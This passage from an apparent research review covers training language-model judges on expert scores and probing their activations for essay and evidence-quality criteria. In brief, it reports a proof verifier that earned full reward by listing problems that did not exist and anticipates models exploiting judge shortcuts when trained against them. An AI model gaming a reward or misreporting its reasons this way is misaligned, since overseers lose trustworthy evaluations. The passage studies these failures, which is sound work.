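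The paramorphic argument is compatible with all of that but gives no reason to expect any of it. Scores could improve while the stated reasons stayed the same. The spread could depend on the width of the training target and on the model's own errors. Gains could vanish on critiques unlike those in the training set, and the score could change with length or polish but not with a new flaw. Probes alone would do little to distinguish the two views, since the criteria could be decodable under either.

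## Experiments that train a language model on expert scores

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is the most direct test so far of what a model can learn from single scores of arguments. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters, to predict the overall ratings in LMCA. The model gives a rating from 0 to 9 in a forward pass, without writing out any reasoning first.

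They left the reasoning out for practical reasons. Training a model to reason in writing would have required a good example of written reasoning for every critique, and experts find it far harder to write out their full reasoning than to give a number. A forward-pass rating is also the same every time, whereas ratings that follow a chain of thought vary between attempts.

Instead of adjusting all of Qwen's weights, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation). The weights in one part of a network form a large matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

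$$W' = W + BA$$

Their adapter had rank 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. If $W$ had 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, they would train 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Such a small correction seems better suited to changing how a model uses what it already computes than to teaching it much that is new, but it is easily large enough to add a shortcut.

The training target was the bell curve centred on the expert's rating. The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate adapter for each split, making three passes (epochs) through the training critiques.

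### Weighted pairwise ranking error

The study's main measure, which comes from Cooper and colleagues, evaluates only the order in which a judge model ranks critiques of the same position. If the expert rates two critiques $y_i$ and $y_j$, with $y_i$ higher, the judge's error is 0 if it ranks them in the same order, $y_i-y_j$ if it reverses them, and half that if it gives them equal scores. For critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43, reversing the order gives an error of 0.02 and a tie gives an error of 0.01. Cooper rated the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 1 and 0, so reversing them gives an error of 1. The measure averages these errors over all pairs for each position, and then over positions.

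On the 951-critique version of LMCA, random guessing scored 0.173 and GPT-5 scored 0.080. In the 52-critique validation study, the human raters' first ratings scored between 0.007 and 0.024 against the average of everyone's final ratings. Cooper and colleagues warn that figures from so few critiques are very uncertain.

A judge that gives the Aunt Dahlia critiques 0.51 and 0.50 has no error on this measure if that order is right. The measure also doesn't depend on how the judge spreads its probabilities over the digits.

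### How much the training helped

Before training, Qwen's error was 0.1082 with forward-pass ratings and 0.0997 with a chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate, and writing out its reasoning helped it more, lowering its error from 0.0651 to 0.0501. Anthropic doesn't give users Opus's token probabilities, so the researchers approximated its forward-pass rating by turning off extended thinking and averaging eight answers on a scale from 0 to 99. Cooper and colleagues had found that extra "thinking" made little difference to models that already wrote out their steps. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112.

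Training reduced the error on all five splits. It closed about half the gap between untrained Qwen and Opus 4.8 with a chain of thought, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three epochs turned out to be too few. On the study's measure of how well the model fitted its own training ratings, it reached only 0.20, so the researchers trained for twelve epochs on one of the splits. They set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation, which left 262 critiques to train on instead of 343. The errors on the test critiques were:

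| | English originals | Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the error with fewer critiques. By then the model's fit to the training ratings was 0.98, so it had learned them almost exactly. It had presumably memorized some of the experts' mistakes too, since experts correct some of their own ratings on a second look, but its ranking of new critiques still improved. This is the study's most impressive result, but it comes from a single split.

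### Where the gain came from

Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. One test set had 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by language models and 42 by people.

| | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before | Scored 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The drop to zero is less informative than it looks, because a model could produce it by simply lowering all its scores. The average rating in LMCA is only a bit over 0.3, so a model trained on the ratings should soon learn to score lower. But lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so the fall in ranking error needs another explanation.

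*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests that the untrained model may have treated fluency and confidence as signs of quality, and that training taught it to give them less weight. If so, the model could have become a better judge without getting better at assessing the arguments themselves.

The way these critiques were selected may also have exaggerated the gain. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with language models and had their best judge models rate them. They shortlisted those on which the judges disagreed most, along with some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final choice by hand. The weak machine-written critiques in LMCA were therefore partly selected for fooling judge models. A random sample would probably have fooled untrained Qwen less often, leaving less for training to correct. The researchers who trained Qwen think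 this effect is fairly weak, because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular.

A more worrying possibility is that the model scores critiques by recognizing who wrote them, a shortcut that Cooper and colleagues warn about. A judge that marked down machine-written critiques and marked up the team's own long ones would do well on the training critiques, and equally well on the test critiques, because both come from the same dataset. One could check this by computing the ranking error only for pairs in which language models wrote both critiques, or people wrote both, but the study doesn't report that figure.

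### Paraphrases and Mandarin translations

The researchers tested the trained models on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations. On the reworded critiques, the trained models kept their advantage over the untrained one, and each critique received almost the same rating as its original. If the models had merely memorized phrases typical of weak critiques, rewording should have removed much of the advantage.

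The untrained model's ratings hardly changed with rewording either, so whatever made it overrate weak critiques must have remained after the rewording. That could be a tidy structure, a confident tone, or an objection that sounds plausible but fails.

The results for Mandarin are more mixed. Ratings of translations were noisier, and on two of the five splits the models trained for three epochs ranked the translations worse than the untrained model did. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early and point to the twelve-epoch run, where the errors in Mandarin and English were nearly equal. But that run used a split where three epochs had already helped in Mandarin, so it doesn't show that longer training would fix the two splits where three epochs had hurt.

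An adapter trained only on English critiques almost halved the error in Mandarin, which reliance on particular English words can't explain. The researchers concede that the model could be using superficial cues that survive paraphrasing, and several would also survive translation. These include a critique's length, a list of four generic worries, and a habit of politely granting the position's merits before objecting. A model could use such features to recognize machine-written critiques in any language.

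The strength of the paraphrase test also depends on who or what reworded the critiques, which the study doesn't report. If a language model rewrote all of them in its own style, human and machine-written critiques would be harder to tell apart, and the gain that remained after paraphrasing would be better evidence that the judge responds to content.

All these tests measure how well the model ranks critiques by overall score. The researchers didn't examine the model's activations, so nobody knows whether training changed what the model represents or only how it converts those representations into a digit. They didn't ask the trained model to rate centrality, strength or correctness, although LMCA has expert ratings of all three for the same critiques. They also didn't compare the spread of the model's digit probabilities with raters' doubt or disagreement. The trained judge could have the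 same ranking error whether or not it represented the experts' reasons and uncertainty.

The researchers hope to use judges like this as reward models, and they expect models trained against these judges to exploit their weaknesses. That training would be a harsh test of whether a judge relies on shortcuts. If the judge rewards length or structure, a model trained against it should start writing critiques that are long and well-structured but bad.

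### When a few hundred scores are not enough

Training on a few hundred scores often works much worse than it did for Qwen. In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026) studied tasks where predicting a number requires careful analysis of a text. They trained NeoBERT, a language model with 250 million parameters, to output the number directly. NeoBERT is an encoder, which means it reads text but doesn't write any. They also prompted GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, without further training, to reason in writing before giving a number.

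They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\text{CCC}=\frac{2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_{\hat y}}{\sigma_y^2+\sigma_{\hat y}^2+(\mu_y-\mu_{\hat y})^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the true scores $y$ and the predictions $\hat y$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their averages and standard deviations. A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC falls when predictions are too high, too low or too bunched together. For example, predictions that correlate perfectly with the true scores and have the same average, but only half the spread, have a CCC of 0.8.

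Their remedy, MENTAT, has two stages. First, in each of three rounds, a language model reviews the items it scored least accurately and rewrites its instructions. Second, it scores each item three times with the best instructions, and a tiny neural network trained on the correct scores combines the three answers into one. The table gives the CCC for each method with 500 labelled examples.

| Task | NeoBERT, trained | GPT-4.1, prompted | GPT-4.1 with MENTAT | GPT-5, prompted | GPT-5 with MENTAT |
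|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the first error in a mathematical solution | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Comparing two answers to a question | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Grading student essays | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Of these labels, the essay grades most closely resemble single scores from experts. The labels for comparing answers are averages of three human judges' judgments, and those for mathematics are calculated from the known location of the error.

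On the mathematics task, NeoBERT gave nearly every solution a score close to the average, because squared error pulls predictions towards the middle. Its squared error was about the same as that of a constant answer and not dramatically worse than GPT-5's, which is why Tchuindjo and Khattab prefer the CCC.

For comparing answers, the problem was mostly too little data. With 1,500 labelled examples instead of 500, NeoBERT reached 0.66, better than any of the prompted models. In essay grading, it improved from 0.19 with 100 examples to 0.65 with 500. So a small model can learn to predict some human scores quite well from the scores alone, and essays probably have many surface features that correlate with high grades.

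MENTAT never changes the language model's weights, so any gain has to come from better instructions and a better way of combining answers. These can only draw out abilities the model already has. MENTAT helped GPT-5 on mathematics but not GPT-4.1, which was weaker at the task to begin with. Tchuindjo and Khattab suggest that GPT-4.1 couldn't reason well enough to understand its own errors.

In a fourth task, models predicted how well an answer followed its instructions. The labels came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, not from people. For this task, the researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. It wrote out its reasoning, but its reward depended only on how close its final number was to the label. The CCC rose slightly, from 0.33 with a detailed prompt to 0.37, but the squared error got worse. MENTAT reached a CCC of 0.43, and GEPA, another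 method for improving prompts, reached 0.46. Each method got a similar and fairly small amount of computation, so longer reinforcement learning might do better.

Qwen 3.6-27B is about a hundred times larger than NeoBERT and was pretrained on far more text. If judging LMCA critiques requires analysis, it makes sense that a few hundred ratings were enough for Qwen but would probably not be enough for NeoBERT.

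### Adding written reasons to the training data

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) tested whether a judge learns much more when its training data includes reasons, using about 100,000 examples. The scores and the reasoning both came from GPT-4, so the models learned to imitate another language model, not human experts. The table shows the average correlation between Mistral-7B's scores and the reference scores on four test sets. Mistral-7B was one of the two models trained.

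| Training | Writes reasoning before scoring? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.247 |
| Scores, standard loss | No | 0.488 |
| Scores and GPT-4's reasoning, standard loss | Yes | 0.557 |
| Scores, squared error | No | 0.623 |
| Scores with squared error, and GPT-4's reasoning | Yes | 0.556 |
| Scores with squared error, and the model's own reasoning (TRACT) | Yes | 0.650 |

The standard loss treats digits as unrelated tokens. If the right score is 1, this loss penalizes a confident 5 no more than a confident 2. Training with squared error on the probability-weighted average of the scores, and using that average as the model's score, improved score-only training far more than adding GPT-4's reasoning did. With squared error, adding GPT-4's reasoning made the model worse.

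To find out why, Chiang and colleagues asked the model trained on GPT-4's reasoning to score its own training items. Its typical error on the five-point scale was 0.12 points when it first read GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when it had to write the reasoning itself. The model had learned to infer GPT-4's scores from GPT-4's reasoning, but not to write reasoning that let it score as accurately.

TRACT therefore adds a second stage. The trained model writes its own reasoning for every training item, and the researchers train a fresh copy of Mistral on that reasoning paired with the original scores. This copy's error is 0.45 with either kind of reasoning. Written reasoning gives a modest benefit over score-only training and seems to help most on unfamiliar material. TRACT and score-only training both score 0.93 on the test set that most resembles the training data. On a test set of multi-turn conversations,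 TRACT scores 0.555 and score-only training scores 0.483.

A model that writes reasons can also learn to give the right scores with the wrong reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that lists the problems in a mathematical proof and scores it. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning to match experts' scores, which did not reward it for finding the experts' reasons. They noticed that it could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while listing problems that didn't exist. They then trained a second model to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score.

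*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) proposes training a language model judge to predict human ratings with the help of explanations from a "teacher", which can be another language model. If the teacher is a language model, its explanations may fit a human's rating without describing the human's reasons for it.

### Training on scores or on comparisons

The form of the labels can also matter. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used three collections of American political texts that crowd workers had compared in pairs. The workers judged which text expressed more fear of immigration, which campaign advertisement was more negative, or which statement in Congress was more of a performance for the public. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these comparisons into a reference score for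 each text.

They then trained one version of DeBERTa, a small encoder, on the comparisons, as a reward model is trained, and another to predict scores estimated from the same comparisons. Learning from the scores took more data and gave less stable results. These scores contained no information beyond what was in the comparisons, so the result doesn't contradict the point that ratings on a fixed scale contain more information than comparisons.

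The next table shows how well models trained on comparisons ranked new texts, as the rank correlation with the reference scores.

| | Fear of immigration | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 500 pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, all pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 500 pairs | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
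| Best prompted model, untrained | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

On the first two tasks, Llama improved little after 500 pairs, while DeBERTa continued to improve. This is roughly what one would expect if Llama, the larger model, mainly needed to learn which of its existing ways of judging to use, while DeBERTa still had to learn some of the task. On grandstanding, both models improved with more data, though Llama's gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

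The models' performance without fine-tuning suggests that they learn to recognize these qualities in pretraining. Experts had scored some of the texts directly, and their scores for advertisements correlated at 0.85 with the crowd's reference scores, compared with 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 72B, which Licht and colleagues only prompted. But how negative an advertisement sounds is much easier to judge than whether an objection to an argument works.

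### Selection, and what was selected

These experiments make it unlikely that Qwen learned to assess philosophical arguments from 262 scores. Before training on them, it already ranked critiques much better than chance. A small adapter was enough to improve it, and the improvement carried over to a language not in the training data. Much smaller models need more labels and sometimes learn nothing.

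The same facts are compatible with the model selecting a shortcut. A pretrained model can presumably already detect machine-written text, length and generic objections, and it would need few ratings to learn that these predict low or high scores. *JudgeProfile* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that selection only reweights existing criteria. For three of the four judges it studied, fine-tuning on all the data beat the best fixed weights for a set of attributes. The suggested explanation is that people trade qualities off differently in different cases, which one set of weights can't capture.

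High accuracy on held-out items can't establish whether a model represents the experts' reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a related task, finding the step at which a recorded attempt at a task went wrong, where the labels were locations rather than expert scores. Before training, a small Qwen model found the right step 5.5% of the time and a larger one 51.4%. After training with LoRA, both found it in at least 310 of 311 held-out records. The researchers then let each record continue past the error, without changing the error itself. The trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while that of the larger model before training fell by only 4.5. The trained models had learned to rely on where the record stopped, which the ordinary test set didn't reveal.

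For a similar control on LMCA, researchers could replace each expert rating with the average rating of critiques that have the same kind of author and a similar length, then train a second adapter on these averages. If the ranking error fell about as much as it did with the real ratings, the experts' individual judgements would have contributed little to the improvement. Researchers could also train a small encoder like NeoBERT on the real ratings. If it did nearly as well as Qwen, the ratings would probably be predictable without much analysis of the arguments.

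If the real ratings clearly did better, the next step would be to test the judge on pairs of critiques with the same author, length and tone that differ in one respect the expert cares about. The Aunt Dahlia critiques could be a model for these pairs, with the "ought" in the wrong premise in one version and the right premise in the other. Untrained Qwen should judge the same pairs, with some rated examples in its prompt and time to reason, since Cooper and colleagues found that examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of their mistakes. Training would have selected an existing ability if it helped only on pairs that the untrained model could already get right under those conditions. If the trained judge also got pairs right that the untrained model failed with every prompt the researchers tried, it would have learned something new from the scores.

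## Reading quality and evidence grades from a model's activations

Linear probes could show whether training on LMCA ratings changed which criteria Qwen represents, but the researchers who did this training examined only the model's output. Most probing studies so far used models not trained on the scores in question, so they show what models represent before such training.

### How a probing study works

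To test whether a model's activations contain information about essay quality, a researcher runs the model once on a grading prompt for each essay and records the activations. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices of activations: those at the last token, which can draw on everything before it, and the average over all tokens of the text being assessed. Essay studies often use the last token of the prompt, because the model would write its score next.

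The researcher then fits the probe. For numerical scores this is often a ridge regression, which chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot h_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the human score for essay $i$ and $h_i$ is its list of activations. The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit the scores of 75 essays exactly, even if the scores were random. For categories, such as grades of evidence, researchers usually use logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the activations into a probability for each category.

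To test the probe on new essays when there are few of them, the researcher can leave one out, fit the probe on the rest, predict the missing score, and repeat this for every essay. A common measure of success is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar y$ the average score. Perfect predictions give 1, predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse is negative.

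If researchers train a probe on each of a model's 40 layers, the best probe will score well partly by luck. They should therefore choose the layer on one set of items and report the result on another. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which probes for how relevant a document is to a search query, also reports results for layers chosen on the test data, but it labels them "oracle" results and excludes them from the main comparison.

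### Controls

A probe that does well on new items has found some pattern, but its accuracy doesn't show what the pattern is. The simplest control is to fit the probe again after assigning the scores to the essays at random. If it does equally well, the original result came from the procedure and not from the activations. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) used another control, a network with random weights. Probes did much worse on it than on the pretrained model, so their accuracy depended on what the model had learned. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) cites a related argument by Hewitt and Liang (2019), who proposed comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that the probe can only memorize. If a probe does well on both tasks, much of its accuracy may come from its own ability to memorize rather than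 from what the activations represent.

None of these controls detects a shortcut, because a shortcut does predict the labels. To detect one, researchers need to measure how well surface features of the text alone predict the labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 off-the-shelf judge models on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations reached 84.6%. But a classifier that used only the lengths of the answers reached 80%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the effects of length and eight other surface features, the probes reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. So the activations did contain something beyond the measured surface features, but much less than one would infer from the original 84.6%.

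Researchers can also test the probe on items from a different source. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes for truthfulness carried over between similar tasks but failed on different kinds of tasks, which suggests that the probes had not detected one general representation of truth. Finally, researchers can intervene on the activations by erasing the information, as *Amnesic Probing* did for grammar, or by steering.

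### The strength of clinical evidence

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) applied most of these controls. It tested whether 22 open-weight models represent the difference between medical claims that rest on several large trials and those that rest on one weak trial. The models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included medical models and models trained to reason in writing. The study changed none of their weights, so it shows what they contained without training on evidence grades.

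The dataset has 20,611 claims graded high, moderate, low or very low. Of these, 741 come from two American expert panels and a published list of medical practices that trials later overturned. The other 19,870 are findings of single trials from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by the database's score for risk of bias, and graded the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. About 96% of the labels therefore come from ranking trials against each other, not from an expert grading the claim.

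The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the last token of each claim. Tayebi Arasteh measured their success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the grade "high", AUROC is how often the probe gives a claim graded high a higher probability of being high than a claim with another grade, over all such pairs. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The figures below are averaged over the four grades, and those covering several models are medians across the models.

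| Classifier and test | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe, shuffled labels | 44.8 |
| Probe, real labels | 71.8 |
| Probe, claims from one source only | 59.9 |
| Probe, new clinical topics | 58.0 |
| Probe, new grading framework | 52.0 |
| Word counts, no language model | 78.9 |

The probes found a signal in every model, with results between 69.5% and 75.7%. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, they were right 22.2% of the time without examples and 21.8% with eight examples, about the same as guessing among four grades. The probes were right about 47% of the time. The figures for stated grades exclude models that failed to give usable answers, six without examples and seven with them.

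However, the gap in accuracy exaggerates the difference between the probes and the models' stated grades, because the probes had learned how common each grade is from 14,425 graded claims. Always answering "low" would be right for 48.5% of the test claims, more often than the median probe. Rank correlation with the true grades is better evidence of the difference. It was 0.34 for the probes' scores, compared with −0.03 for the models' stated grades without examples and 0.08 with them.

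The other controls suggest that the probes mostly detect wording, rather than a representation of evidence strength that is missing from the model's answers. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of characters did better than the probes on any of the 22 models. When Tayebi Arasteh compared pairs of claims with different grades, this classifier also ordered them correctly more often than the probes did, by about 8 percentage points, however similar the wording. The probes did detect more than length, hedging and rare words, since they beat a classifier built on those features by 11.3 points. The signal was already nearly at full strength in the lower third of the network, which also fits a signal closely tied to wording.

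The results on new sources are consistent with this. Probes trained on two of the three grading frameworks did no better than chance on the third. On new topics, results ranged from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The high figures occurred where a topic's claims came from one source with its own pattern of grades, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the source. Recognizing the source probably also helps in the main result. No Trialstreamer claim is graded "high", so a probe that recognizes Trialstreamer's style can rule out that grade.

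The probes may not have been very good. A probe given both the activations and the word-count classifier's score had an AUROC 5.6 points lower than the word-count classifier alone. A well-fitted probe could have relied on the word-count score and ignored the activations, so the drop suggests overfitting. A better probe might find somewhat more signal in the activations, but that alone would not explain why the signal failed to carry over to new frameworks.

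Overfitting might also explain why probes generally did worse on larger Qwen3 models. AUROC fell from 75.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4% at 14 billion, then rose slightly to 72.5% at 32 billion. Larger models usually have more activations at each position, which gives a probe more weights to overfit, and the study used the same penalty on large weights for every model. Tayebi Arasteh suggests instead that small models represent the wording of the text more directly, so a linear probe can easily find the relevant words. Probes on models trained to reason in writing scored 2.2 points lower than probes on the others, while medical training made no reliable difference.

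Well-supported claims are more often true, so the signal for evidence grade could simply have reflected truth. In the full dataset, the direction for evidence grade predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2%. Tayebi Arasteh therefore built a subset in which true and false claims were equally common within each grade, and there the AUROC fell to 50.4%, about chance. The angle between the grade and truth directions was 90°, but this is little further evidence that they are distinct, because the angle was also about 89° in the full dataset, where the grade direction did predict truth. The balanced subset contained only high and low grades, which came largely from different sources, and a direction that detected the source would also fail to predict truth. The signal is therefore distinct from truth, but it may not represent strength of evidence.

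Finally, Tayebi Arasteh steered six models along the grade direction and measured their expressed certainty. This changed expressed certainty no more reliably than steering along a random direction, and the grade direction had the larger effect in only three of the six models. The experiment did not test the grade a model would give, and Tayebi Arasteh draws no causal conclusion from it.

The grade is decodable, but there is no evidence that the models use it. The test was hard, though, because a Trialstreamer grade depends on how well researchers ran a trial, while the claim reports only what they found. An expert who saw only the claim would probably struggle too. In LMCA, by contrast, the position and critique contain most of what the expert needs to judge them.

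### Probes for essay scores

Essays are closer to that situation, because the human rater sees the same text as the model. *Activations as Features* used essays written for eight prompts and published models that it did not train on the essay scores. The researchers fitted a separate ridge regression, or probe, to each attention head, a small part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. They fitted the probes on essays for seven of the prompts and tested them on essays for the eighth. A Llama 2 model with 32 layers of 32 heads needed 1,024 probes.

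The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large errors more than small ones. The best heads in Qwen3-8B averaged 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier scoring system. But the researchers chose each head by its result on the test essays, so 0.65 is higher than a probe would score on essays from a new prompt. They acknowledge that they can't claim to have beaten the earlier systems because of this choice.

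Comparing the study's results for different inputs is more informative, because the choice of heads should have inflated them all in a similar way. Llama 2 reached 0.65 with the full input, which included the essay prompt and an instruction to evaluate the essay for a particular trait. It reached 0.54 without the instruction and 0.53 with only the essay. The probe's results therefore depend on the task the model is given, which makes it less likely that the activations only record surface features such as length.

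The study also computed a direction for each trait by comparing the average activations of essays with different scores. For five of the eight prompts, the directions for different traits had an average cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For the other three, the average ranged from about 0.6 to more than 0.85, depending on the model. The traits therefore mostly shared one broad direction for quality, with some differences between them. Because the directions come from human scores, they would be similar whenever essays that were good on one trait tended to be good on the others.

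*From Texts to Scores* (Zuo, You and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes could also read essay quality from the activations of eight language models, in two English datasets and one Portuguese one. The information built up across the layers and partly carried over to new essay prompts, even where the rubrics differed. Nonlinear probes added little. The study also identified individual neurons whose activations correlated strongly with essay scores and responded to targeted intervention. For longer essays, more of these neurons were in deeper layers. A model could have such neurons for an overall score without representing grammar or argument separately.

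### Six criteria in 25 language models

Huang and colleagues tested whether models represent separate scoring criteria. They used 25 open-weight base models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. Base models are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and none of these had been trained on the essay scores in the study. The texts were 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for university students in Taiwan. The test has three writing tasks and a rubric with six criteria, though not every criterion applies to every task. Each response had one overall human score and no separate ratings for the criteria.

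| | Short answers | Opinion emails | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated responses | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| Average length in words | 47 | 117 | 214 |
| Mean peak $R^2$ across models | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Models where the probe beat chance | 9 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Pairs of texts behind each criterion's direction | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Mean separation of the criteria | −0.22 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The peak $R^2$ is the value at each model's best layer. Huang and colleagues chose that layer using the same responses they tested the probe on, so the values are somewhat too high. To check whether the results could be due to chance, they shuffled the scores 1,000 times and corrected for the number of layers. This check shows that the probes for the longer tasks found something related to the scores, though length might explain part of the relationship.

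By the final layer, the median $R^2$ was 34% below its peak, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task the probe did worse than predicting the average score. *Beyond the Surface* similarly reports that a judge's middle-to-upper layers often match human scores better than its final layer does. A model's score doesn't necessarily reflect everything a probe can find in earlier layers.

#### Damaging one criterion at a time

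To find a direction for each criterion, Huang and colleagues needed texts that differed in only one respect. They took 26 highly rated responses and had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, make them worse on one criterion at a time. In the prompt, they quoted the official description of poor performance on that criterion and instructed the model to keep the meaning and the other criteria unchanged and the length within 10% of the original. For example, a student's phrase "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" in the version with worse grammar and "Three tuors will be given" in the version with worse spelling.

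This gave 104 damaged texts. Two trained BESTEP raters separately compared each one with its original, and both correctly identified the criterion Llama had damaged every time. The intended damage was therefore recognizable, but it was not always the only change. The misspelled version of the example above also lost some capital letters, which might affect a model's assessment of grammar.

The direction for a criterion is the average activations of the original texts minus the average activations of the damaged ones. To see whether the criteria were separable, Huang and colleagues compared each direction with those for the same criterion in the other tasks and with those for other criteria in the same task. The table's last row gives the first similarity minus the second. In emails and essays, the direction for a criterion such as grammar was more similar to those for the same criterion in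 the other tasks, but in short answers it was more similar to those for other criteria in the same task.

Some pairs of criteria were much more distinct than others. After correction for noise, the similarity was −0.10 between grammar and the relevance of the argument, 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary, and 0.61 between cohesion and vocabulary. Grammar and spelling had a similarity of 1.00, but only the short answers include both. Each direction there was estimated from five pairs of texts, and the texts damaged on one criterion may also have been damaged on the other.

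#### Steering towards a better score

Next, Huang and colleagues added these directions to the activations while the models scored the damaged texts. They measured the change in the forward-pass rating, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible scores. They reasoned that if a model treats grammar as a separate criterion, steering along the grammar direction should raise the rating of a text with damaged grammar more than steering along the vocabulary direction does.

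Steering raised scores for five of the six criteria. Adding a criterion's own direction to texts with that criterion damaged raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average, on scales that went up to 5 or 6. But matching the direction to the damage added only 0.007 points, or 1.7% of the matching direction's effect. This share was 1.9% in the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters. It reached 8.3% among the most reliably measured quarter of the directions, so noise may hide part of the advantage, though probably not most of it.

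The exception was the relevance of the argument, whose direction was among the most distinct, yet steering along it had no detectable effect on the score. A criterion can therefore be separable without any sign that the model uses it. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, and a direction taken from the probe for the human score had a weaker effect than the criterion directions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' own scores may depend more on surface features of the language than on the information about quality that the probe found.

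The matching direction's small advantage does not show that the models lack separate criteria, because the outcome was the overall score. A model could keep its criteria completely separate and still show no advantage if it averaged them. For example, if a model averages its estimates of grammar and vocabulary, a text with 2 for grammar and 5 for vocabulary gets 3.5. Raising either estimate by 1 raises the score to 4, so steering along the grammar direction helps no more than steering along the vocabulary direction, even though only the grammar is poor. The matching direction would have an advantage if the weakest criterion limited the score, or if an estimate that was already high had little room to rise. A more direct test would ask the model to rate grammar and vocabulary separately and check whether steering along the grammar direction mainly changes the grammar rating.

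One of the study's controls gives better evidence for a shared general impression. Huang and colleagues removed from each direction the component that all the criteria in a task had in common. The remainder lowered the score by about 0.09 points instead of raising it, roughly the same effect as a random direction. When they removed only the overlap between two particular criteria, both remainders still raised the score relative to a random direction, by 0.19 points if they matched the damage and 0.18 if they didn't. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from something that all the criteria share, which might be a general impression of quality or just the difference between a student's text and one that Llama had damaged.

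The small sample limits these conclusions. All the directions depend on the same 26 responses, and each rests on 5 to 12 pairs of texts. The advantage of the matching direction is uncertain for any single pair of criteria. For grammar against vocabulary, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.11 points, so there may be no advantage or a fairly large one. The models were also poor judges, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their scores and the human ones. Qwen 3.6-27B, which learned to rank LMCA critiques well, is more than twice as large as any of these models.

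### The halo effect

Huang and colleagues point out that if the models do combine the criteria into one general impression, this might reflect how people rate. Researchers have long documented the halo effect in essay marking. If human ratings blend grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, a model that blends them may be representing those ratings accurately. The study can't test this because its 75 responses have no human ratings for separate criteria.

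The models can't have copied these raters, though, since nobody had trained them on the raters' scores. They might have picked up a halo effect from other people's assessments of writing in their pretraining text. But a model could also combine criteria because they go together in real writing. Students with good grammar often have a large vocabulary, so even a rater with no halo effect would give correlated scores. Correlated scores alone therefore don't show that a rater let one impression influence the other scores.

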